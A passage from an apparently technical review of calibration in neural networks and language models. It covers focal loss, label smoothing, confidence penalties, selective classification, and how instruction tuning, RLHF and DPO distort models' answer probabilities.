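| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 0.175 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 0.044 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.153 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups (articles by topic) | 0.179 | 0.136 | 0.087 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.161 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

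Mukhoti and colleagues' explanation concerns memorised images, for which the optimal report under focal loss is still 1, but there is much less to gain from approaching it than under cross-entropy. At a report of 0.9, the gradient towards 1 is about 3% as strong as under cross-entropy when γ = 2, and 0.4% as strong when γ = 3. The network's weights therefore grow less, and so does its confidence in its mistakes. Mukhoti and colleagues also interpret focal loss as cross-entropy plus a bonus for spreading probability across classes, although they show only a bound, not an equality. They acknowledge in a footnote that the loss is not proper.

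The Brier column suggests that much of the improvement doesn't require an improper loss. The Brier penalty also flattens as the reported probability nears 1, and on the image datasets it achieved most of the same reduction in ECE. However, it sometimes reduced accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the error rate was 53.2% with the Brier loss, compared with 49.8% with cross-entropy and 49.7% with focal loss.

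### When two errors cancel

Komisarenko and Kull explain the improvement by splitting focal loss into two steps. A fixed function, the same one that recovers the true probability, first raises the network's confidence, and a proper loss then scores the raised probability. Training can make the raised probabilities overconfident, as it does under any proper loss, but the network's own reports stay lower. For example, with two classes and γ = 2, overfitting might drive a raised probability to 0.95 when the network is right about only 75% of such images. The network's own report is then 0.75, which matches its accuracy by coincidence.

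With two classes, the confidence-raising function is almost identical to temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 (about 0.37 at γ = 2 and 0.27 at γ = 3). Komisarenko and Kull reason that if overfitting requires a temperature of 2 to 2.5, and focal loss contributes the equivalent of a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5, the product is about 1 and no further correction is needed.

The film reviews, the one case where γ = 3 made calibration worse, fit this account well. They have two classes, and the network trained with cross-entropy needed a temperature of 1.8. Multiplying by 0.27 predicts that the focal-loss network would need a temperature of about 0.49, and Mukhoti and colleagues found that 0.5 was best. The original overconfidence was mild enough that focal loss overcorrected it and left the network underconfident. The arithmetic is less reliable for the image datasets, which have ten or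 more classes. Even with three or four classes, the match to temperature scaling is looser, with gaps of up to eight percentage points at large γ.

The caution that focal loss adds does not adjust to how much a model overfits, so the best γ varies. On CIFAR-10, Charoenphakdee and colleagues got the lowest ECE with γ = 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, γ = 1 for 20 layers and γ = 2 for 110 layers. When they gave the 110-layer network only a tenth of the training images, the best value rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets both make memorising easier, so focal loss had more overconfidence to offset. Applying the recovery transformation to the 110-layer network worsened its calibration on CIFAR-10, because it removed the caution that was offsetting this overconfidence. The transformation helped on a larger dataset of house numbers, where overfitting was milder. Across 30 further datasets, focal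 loss was mostly worse than cross-entropy until the researchers applied the transformation.

Too high a γ can also make a network underconfident. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, remeasured the networks from Mukhoti's experiments. For one design on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell steadily from 0.209 with cross-entropy to 0.045 at γ = 3, but for another on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.016 at γ = 2 to 0.020 at γ = 3. At γ = 7, Komisarenko and Kull needed temperatures of 0.65 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on CIFAR-10 to correct the underconfidence.

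Focal loss can improve calibration even when temperature scaling is also applied. After temperature scaling in Komisarenko and Kull's experiments, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.030 for cross-entropy and 0.013 for focal loss with γ = 3. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy did better, with an ECE of 0.010 against 0.015 for focal loss. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities therefore has to check each γ on held-out data, as with a temperature, but each new γ requires retraining the network.

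## Label smoothing

Label smoothing limits a network's confidence by changing the training labels, whereas focal loss does so by reducing the loss on predictions that are already good. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a share ε of that probability and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes, so the correct class gets 1 − ε + ε/*K* and each of the others gets ε/*K*. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, those values are 0.91 and 0.01. Training then minimises cross-entropy against the softened labels.

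Developers adopted label smoothing because it often raises accuracy. Many training recipes for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, now include it by default.

### A recoverable shift

Let *p*ᵢ be the true probability of class *i*. The softened label for class *i* is 1 − ε + ε/*K* when that class is correct and ε/*K* when it isn't, so on average it is (1 − ε)*p*ᵢ + ε/*K*. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, which means that the expected loss depends only on this average. And since cross-entropy is strictly proper, the best report equals the average:

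*q*ᵢ = (1 − ε)*p*ᵢ + ε/*K*.

Label smoothing has the same effect on the expected loss as replacing each true label, with probability ε, with one chosen at random. The network therefore minimizes its expected loss by predicting the probabilities of the altered labels rather than those of the true labels.

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and ten classes, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.73 when the true probability is 0.8, 0.91 when it is 1, and 0.01 when it is 0. Only a probability of 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, stays the same. Label smoothing is therefore not a proper score. Horowitz and Gal (2026) note this in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* and keep plain cross-entropy in their own calibration method for this reason.

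Anyone who knows ε and *K* can reverse the shift with

*p*ᵢ = (*q*ᵢ − ε/*K*)/(1 − ε),

which turns 0.73 back into 0.8. In theory, then, label smoothing with any ε below 1 is a recoverable distortion. Real networks don't sit exactly at the optimum, though. If one reports 0.95, the formula gives a "true probability" of 1.04.

The same shift limits overfitting, because the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the score of the correct class and the other scores. With the softened labels above, the best gap on a memorised image is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and a wider gap increases the loss.

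### The confidence penalty

A related method leaves the labels alone and pays the network for spreading its probability. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract β times the entropy *H* of the report from the cross-entropy. Entropy, −∑*q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even spread over the classes. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero for each class score gives

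*p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ[1 + β(log *q*ᵢ + *H*)].

With two classes this becomes *p* = *q* + β*q*(1 − *q*) log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). For *p* = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the solution is *q* ≈ 0.78. The equation has no closed-form solution for *q*, but it gives *p* directly from any reported *q*, so this distortion can be reversed too.

The table compares the optimal reports for two classes:

| True probability | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 1 |
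|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99995 | 0.78 |

A weak confidence penalty barely lowers near-certain reports, whereas label smoothing lowers them more than any others. Pereyra and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of a divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Label smoothing penalises the divergence of the uniform distribution from the report, which becomes infinite if the report gives any class zero probability. The confidence penalty uses the divergence of the report from the uniform distribution, which cannot exceed log *K* for *K* classes.

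Pereyra and colleagues chose the β that performed best on each task, which ranged from 0.1 for small photographs to 2.5 for translation. On a standard language-modelling test, β = 2 lowered perplexity on unseen text from 78.4 to 74.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so training on an improper objective improved a strictly proper score. As with focal loss, making the model less confident offset some of the harm from overfitting.

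### Calibration on images and translations

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, first showed that label smoothing could calibrate a network about as well as temperature scaling:

| Task | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, with temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.1 |
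| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.1 |

ECE misses some of what cross-entropy measures. With label smoothing, the translation model produced better translations and its ECE fell by two thirds, but its cross-entropy on unseen text was worse than that of the model trained with ordinary labels, whatever temperature the researchers applied to either model.

More recent results are mixed. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained 50-layer ResNets and found that label smoothing cut ECE from 0.092 to 0.040 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.055 to 0.038 on Tiny-ImageNet, but raised it from 0.034 to 0.037 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network was already right about 95% of the time, which left little overconfidence to correct. Focal loss had a lower ECE on all three datasets.

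One weakness of label smoothing is that it uses the same ε for every image, however confident the network is. *ACLS* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2023) shows that several other calibration losses also amount to softening the labels, but differ in when and how much they do so. Its own method softens the predicted class's label more as that class's score rises. On Tiny-ImageNet, this method reached an ECE of 0.011, compared with 0.032 for ordinary label smoothing.

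Müller and colleagues also found that smoothing discards information. A network trained on ordinary labels learns that one picture of a dog looks a little like a wolf and another a little like a fox. Smoothed labels give every wrong class the same probability, so the network learns to place every training image of a class at about the same distance from all the other classes. The lost information matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

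*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) confirms that label smoothing erases differences between images of the same class, but finds that it preserves the relations between classes. It also finds that teacher models trained with smoothing still work for distillation in image classification and translation.

### Worse at knowing when to decline

In selective classification, a model answers only the cases it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person, as a diagnostic system might defer to a doctor. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. As with AUROC, only the order of the confidences matters, so a badly calibrated model can still do well.

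*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) compares networks that differ only in the smoothing strength, ε. The main tests used a 50-layer ResNet and a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and a network trained to label every pixel in the street scenes of Cityscapes. Smoothing often lowered the error rate slightly when the network had to answer everything. As coverage (the share of inputs answered) fell, the smoothed networks came to have higher error rates than the unsmoothed ones, and stronger smoothing did more damage. The effect was weaker in small networks trained on tabular data. When only 1% of the accepted ImageNet answers were allowed to be wrong, the smoothed networks could answer almost none of the images. In one street scene, both the smoothed and the unsmoothed network labelled part of the pavement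 as road, but only the smoothed one ranked that error among its most confident predictions.

The damage grew on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, and let each network answer the 10% it was most confident about, or 9,088 images:

| ε | ResNet: wrong photographs | ResNet: wrong sketches | ResNet: error rate | Transformer: error rate |
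|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Even ε = 0.1, a common setting, nearly tripled the ResNet's errors among the answers it was surest of.

Xia and colleagues explain this through the gradient, the slope of the loss that training follows downhill. For the score of class *i*, the gradient is *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ under cross-entropy and *q*ᵢ − (1 − ε)*p*ᵢ − ε/*K* under label smoothing. Label smoothing therefore adds ε(*p*ᵢ − 1/*K*) to the gradient, which pushes the score down when this term is positive. For the class with the highest score, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the prediction is right, so label smoothing holds down the top score more when the prediction is more likely to be right.

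In a ten-class problem, a half-trained network might give the same confidence, 0.6, to its predictions for two images, even though the first prediction is right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. Cross-entropy alone would raise the first image's top score with a force of 0.3 and lower the second's with a force of 0.3. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 adds a downward push of 0.08 on the first and 0.02 on the second, so the net forces are 0.22 up and 0.32 down. The two scores still move apart, but more slowly, because the combined force separating them is 10% weaker. This calculation shows the direction of the damage but not its size, since a 10% weaker force doesn't by itself account for three times as many errors.

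The formula for the optimal report, (1 − ε)*p* + ε/*K*, doesn't show any of this. It always rises with *p*, so a network that reached the optimum on every image would rank its predictions perfectly. But the formula describes only where training should end. The two images above have the same report and different true probabilities, so the network can't be at the optimum for both. The uneven push matters when a network fits some images much better than others, as real networks do. It did the most harm on the sketches, which the networks fitted worst. The inverse formula can't undo the harm, because it leaves the reports in the same order.

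The networks keep some of the missing information in their raw scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so top scores of 4 and 6 can give the same confidence. Xia and colleagues found that, among predictions with equal confidence, a smoothed network's top score tended to be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. In networks trained with ordinary labels, right and wrong predictions had similar top scores.

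That pattern makes a fix possible. Cattelan and Silva had earlier proposed logit normalisation, which divides the top logit (a class score before softmax) by the size of all the logits together and ranks predictions by the result. Suppose a two-class network gives one image logits of 4 and 2, and another 6 and 4. Softmax gives both a confidence of 0.88. Dividing by the root of the summed squares gives 0.89 and 0.83, so the second image, with its suspiciously high top logit, ranks lower. The developer chooses the exponent, here 2, on held-out data. The fix brought the smoothed networks close to the unsmoothed ones at low coverage while keeping their accuracy, and made little difference to networks trained without smoothing. However, it produces a ranking score, not a probability.

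### When the data change

Developers often most want a model to be cautious when its inputs differ from its training data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner or wildlife photographs from a new location. They compared cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing with ε = 0.05, an entropy penalty with β = 0.1, and the last two combined.

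For models trained from scratch, the combination gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. On two tasks, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone. But the combination often worsened calibration on data like the training set, especially when the researchers fine-tuned large pretrained models. Images from an unfamiliar scanner make a model more overconfident, and a fixed reduction in confidence large enough to correct this can make it underconfident on familiar ones. Once Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated the models after training, no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

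These results are compatible with the harm Xia and colleagues found on sketches. Smoothing can bring average confidence closer to average accuracy on shifted data while leaving more wrong answers among the predictions with the highest confidence.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning a language model on instructions and good replies tends to make its answer probabilities overconfident. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with label smoothing (ε = 0.1) and without it. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Smoothing lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in every comparison and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on one of the datasets, and from 0.341 to 0.020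 for Gemma 2 2B.

The benefit shrank in smaller versions of Llama 3. The paper's explanation is that a small model with a very large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability on a few tokens, so it has less overconfidence to correct. Gemma 2 2B improved a lot even though it is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, which the paper attributes to a design that caps the model's scores.

A follow-up, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested models on translated exams in up to 42 languages. Fine-tuning raised confidence even in languages missing from the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Smoothing reduced the average ECE for every combination of model, fine-tuning data and exam, although some gains were small:

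| Model and fine-tuning data | Exam | ECE, base model | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

The shift in the optimal report can explain very little of this improvement. In a language model, *K* is the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2, so smoothing moves a tenth of the probability onto tokens that are almost all irrelevant to the question. The experimenters then rescaled the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1. If the model's true probabilities for two options are 0.9 and 0.1, the optimal reports are about 0.81 and 0.09, and rescaling returns them to 0.9 and 0.1. The improvement must therefore come mainly from restraining overconfidence during fine-tuning,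 so it should depend on how overconfident the model would otherwise become.

The smoothing strength, ε, still needs tuning. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) varied ε from 0 to 0.2 for an older kind of language model that rated the difficulty of sentences. The model did best at 0.1, was overconfident at 0 and made worse predictions at 0.15 and above. Smoothed language models have lower ECE, but smoothing may still damage their ranking, as it did in the image classifiers that Xia and colleagues studied.

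## Preference training and the probabilities models give to answers

Ordinary fine-tuning worsened the calibration of the language models that Huang and colleagues tested, so the base models must have been somewhat calibrated, even though they had learned only to predict text. Most chat models then go through preference training, in which developers collect judgements of which of two replies is better and train the model to write the preferred kind. This usually makes a model more useful, but often leaves its answer probabilities too high.

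### Why base models tend to be calibrated

The base model described earlier gives its most likely answers a probability of 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time. If we count only whether the most likely answer is right, lowering its probability to 60% would reduce the model's expected cross-entropy from 0.696 to 0.673. This simple adjustment multiplies the odds of that answer, in all its wordings, by 0.64. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's answer probabilities match the observed frequencies if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

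The proof does not show whether training finds such adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the easily learned ones, and they acknowledge that parts of their argument lack proofs. The assumption is fairly modest, because a model can miss many difficult improvements and know little about a subject but still be calibrated.

The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. A language model generates one token at a time, and "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens. To make all of these replies less likely, the model has to change the probability of the first token, so it has to estimate how often each opening leads to Paris, but not whether Paris is correct.

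Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on five base models from the Qwen2.5 family. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each model and trained these parameters to predict the model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. On grade-school maths problems, the models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Calibration was poor when the answers were hard to predict, which happened mainly when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

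The same argument helps explain why base language models avoid the overconfidence of many image classifiers. Language model developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. But those who train image classifiers care more about the error rate, and often continue while the test loss gets worse, as it did for the ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained.

### Direct answers and step-by-step answers

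In their main experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned. They used two datasets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, they estimated the model's confidence from 50 sampled replies and checked whether the most common answer was right. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that uses a smooth average instead of bins.

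Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a phrase or a full sentence. Even those with under a billion parameters did well. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Those models differ from base models in several ways, so a comparison within one family is more informative. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on example replies and a version that was fine-tuned the same way and then trained with DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. The other two were better calibrated, and both had been trained only on cross-entropy, the case the theory covers. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration under other objectives, but it doesn't rule it out. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also finds that overconfidence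 is the main fault of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B.

Even without preference training, base models that were well calibrated when they answered maths problems immediately were underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. The model's answer was decided by a vote among its replies, and its confidence was the share of replies that gave the winning answer. Suppose 30 of 50 replies reach the right answer and the other 20 make assorted mistakes. The model's confidence is 0.6, but if the right answer wins the vote on nearly every question, its accuracy is close to 100%. The underconfidence comes partly from the vote, because 0.6 is an accurate estimate of the chance that any single reply is right.

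Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on the questions as well as the training.

### Early multiple-choice studies

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early and much-cited comparison of calibration before and after post-training, measured on part of MMLU. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. OpenAI compared only these two models, so the results don't show which stage of post-training worsened calibration.

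The plots cover all four options of each question, which makes the error smaller than it would be for the chosen option alone. For example, a model might give its chosen option a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and be right 80% of the time. The probability for the chosen option is then 0.17 too high, and the other three are too low by a total of 0.17. The average error over the four options is 0.085, half the error for the chosen one.

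*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their chat versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. At every size, the chat versions had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over seven tasks. The larger chat models were about as accurate as their base models or more accurate, but they were still less well calibrated.

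The base models were well calibrated only when the prompt included a few worked examples. Without examples, they often began their replies with something other than an option letter. If a model starts with a letter only 40% of the time, and picks B in 70% of those cases, the measured probability of B is 0.28. He et al. therefore distinguish uncertainty about the format of a reply from uncertainty about the answer. Worked examples settle the format and leave uncertainty about the answer largely unchanged. The chat models were overconfident with or without examples.

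### The optimal answer probabilities under preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. First, developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of replies. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the odds of raters preferring reply 1 to reply 2 are e^(*r*₁ − *r*₂). Then developers train the language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well.

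Let ρᵢ be the reference model's probability for answer *i*, and πᵢ the probability after training. The objective to maximise is

∑πᵢ*r*ᵢ − β∑πᵢ log(πᵢ/ρᵢ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so *r*ᵢ − β log(πᵢ/ρᵢ) must be the same for every answer. This gives

πᵢ = ρᵢe^(*r*ᵢ/β)/*Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward, an operation known as exponential tilting.

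Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first earns a reward 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The original odds are 1.5. Training multiplies them by e², or 7.4, which makes them 11.1 and raises the first answer's probability to about 0.92. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the objective's value is 0.60 at the original probability, 0.79 at the optimum and 0.74 when the first answer's probability is 1.

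The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Truth can affect the result only through the reference model's probabilities and the raters' preferences. If both answers earn the same reward, the optimal probabilities are the same as the reference model's, so if the reference model is calibrated, the optimal model is too.

With Bradley–Terry rewards, the formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that this can mean the 10th or even the 100th power. If the reference model gives two answers 0.5 each, the optimal probability of the more popular one is:

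| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an interpretation of this training as Bayesian inference, in which the base model's probabilities are the prior and the exponential of the reward serves as the evidence. Under this interpretation, setting β to 0.1 counts the raters' preference ten times, as if it were ten independent pieces of evidence that agreed. The resulting confidence is justified only if the preference is that informative.

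### A proper score for the wrong event

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF but doesn't need a separate reward model. It uses β log(π/ρ) as the reward and fits the raters' comparisons directly by minimising cross-entropy. That loss is a strictly proper score, but it scores predictions of which reply a rater prefers. To predict a 60% preference when β is 0.1, the model has to multiply the odds of the preferred answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Rewarding accurate predictions of raters' choices therefore distorts the answer probabilities.

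*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three methods of training Qwen3-4B on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. On the classification tasks, each DPO pair consisted of the correct label and a randomly chosen wrong one, with β set to 0.05.

Suppose such pairs compare two labels, and that among questions the model can't tell apart, label A is correct 80% of the time and label B 20%. Under supervised fine-tuning, the optimal probability for A is 0.8. Under DPO, A is preferred in 80% of the comparisons, so the optimum multiplies A's odds by 4²⁰, about a trillion. Real training stops far short of that, but it pushes the model towards near-certainty about a label that is wrong 20% of the time.

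### When the tilt is recoverable

Some preferences don't change the probabilities a model gives to answers. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in 60 of 100 replies and "Rome" in the other 40, and half of the replies for each answer are polite. If raters reward only politeness, training makes polite replies more common, but Paris stays at 60%. The probabilities do change if style is correlated with the answer. If 50 of the 60 Paris replies sound confident but only 10 of the 40 Rome replies do, tripling the weight of confident replies raises Paris from 60% to about 73%.

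In a supervised fine-tuning experiment, He and colleagues tried to change only the format of a model's answers. They trained Llama 13B on the simple task of judging whether two questions were duplicates, then tested it on MMLU. When the loss covered only the opening bracket before the option letter, the model learned to answer in the right format and its calibration stayed close to that of the base model prompted with examples. When the loss covered the letter itself, alone or with the bracket, the model became overconfident. The method requires cleanly separating the format from the answer, and He and colleagues don't know how to do that for open-ended questions.

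When preferences change the answer probabilities, anyone who knows the reward gap and β can reverse the change. In the earlier example, dividing the final odds of 11.1 by 7.4 gives the original odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. But the gap usually varies from question to question. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.8 and has a reward gap of 0.51 also ends at 0.92. A user who sees 0.92 in both cases can't tell which answer the reference model gave the higher probability, though a developer with the reward model could.

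Temperature scaling recovers the original probabilities only in a special case. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) distinguishes raising all the reference probabilities to a power from tilting them by a reward. Dividing the scores by a suitable temperature exactly reverses the power, but it reverses a tilt only if the rewards follow the reference model's probabilities. For example, if 60% of raters prefer an answer whenever the model gives it 0.6, and likewise for every other probability, then β = 1 squares the odds and a temperature of 2 restores them.

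Real chat models don't seem to fit this special case. He et al. applied a single temperature of 2.5 to Llama-2-Chat 70B across the subjects in MMLU. Expected calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 in abstract algebra and from 0.37 to 0.19 in moral scenarios, but rose from 0.07 to 0.24 in jurisprudence and from 0.05 to 0.15 in high-school government and politics. Some of this variation may come from the base model, whose own calibration errors would remain even if the temperature perfectly undid the training.

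A small β makes the reference probabilities even harder to recover. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 both end above 0.999. The two final probabilities still differ, but someone who samples 50 replies to each question will almost certainly see 50 identical answers. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward and no longer depends on the reference probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse, because the model gives no probability to the answer a minority prefers, however large that minority is.

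### Matching preferences instead of amplifying them

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the reference model can also cause preference collapse. They sampled pairs of replies and found that the reference model often gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one reply, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that reply length is the cause, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

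If the average token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token reply is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as a 30-token one. If 60% of raters prefer the longer reply and β = 1, which doesn't amplify their preference, the trained model should still favour the shorter reply by about 683 to 1, almost eliminating the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues also show that this bias remains when a different divergence replaces the usual penalty and doesn't depend on errors in the reward model.

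Their remedy replaces the penalty with −log π, so the objective becomes the average reward plus the entropy of the model's replies. The reference model drops out of the formula, and the optimal probability of each reply is proportional to e^*r*, which reproduces the raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other term of this type does this, apart from additions that don't affect the optimum. Pereyra and colleagues used the same entropy bonus with cross-entropy, where it moved the optimal report away from the true probabilities. Here, maximizing the reward alone would make the model certain of one answer, and an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 offsets this by the right amount.

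The plain version fails on real text because most sequences of tokens are nonsense, and without the reference model little stops the trained model from producing them. When trained with it, the small model OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to replies to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

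The measure of success was the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The modified method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama's replies also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6.

A model whose probabilities match raters' preferences may still be miscalibrated about facts. If 60% of raters prefer a false answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6. The method gives calibrated probabilities only where the share of raters who prefer an answer equals the chance that it is right. Xiao and colleagues intend it for prompts with no single correct answer, such as questions of opinion, and they didn't test calibration against outcomes.

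### Where the results conflict

Researchers disagree most about supervised fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it harmed calibration much less than DPO did in the Mistral family. A study by He and colleagues found that both supervised fine-tuning and preference training made 7-billion-parameter Llama models more confident on MMLU, regardless of how their accuracy changed. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported nearly the opposite of Nakkiran's result. They found that instruction tuning worsened LLaMA-7B's calibration and that three subsequent rounds of RLHF did not worsen it further.

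The fine-tuning data may explain much of this. Cross-entropy rewards a model for predicting the text it trains on. In *Know When You're Wrong*, that text consisted of correct answers to the kind of question in the test, so the loss rewarded accurate probabilities that an answer was correct. Instruction data consist of good replies to many kinds of request, and a model can learn their confident style without learning how often its own answers are right. Small datasets also make overfitting more likely. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration generally got worse with each pass through the data, and that Alpaca, a set of replies generated by a GPT model, did more harm than a more varied set written by volunteers.

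Their finding that RLHF was harmless has limits too. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. LoRA had prevented most of the harm from instruction tuning in their own experiments, so it may have prevented harm from RLHF as well. They also applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, whose calibration had already suffered.

The effect of model size is also disputed. Zhu and colleagues tested base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that larger ones were better calibrated at recalling facts and answering MMLU questions. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no such trend. Zhu's tests used the probability of the next token, while Nakkiran's used the share of sampled replies with the same meaning. On MMLU, all of Zhu's models scored only slightly above chance, and the larger ones had a lower ECE because they were less confident.

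Chat models are also more sensitive to the prompt, which makes tests with a single wording less reliable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2 with its chat version on reworded versions of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings, while the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was worded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

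## Preference training and the confidence models state

Preference training scores whole replies, including any statement of confidence. If a chat model writes "I'm 90% sure", that phrase can raise or lower its reward, but the usual procedure doesn't check whether such replies are right 90% of the time.

### How a reward model learns to favour confidence

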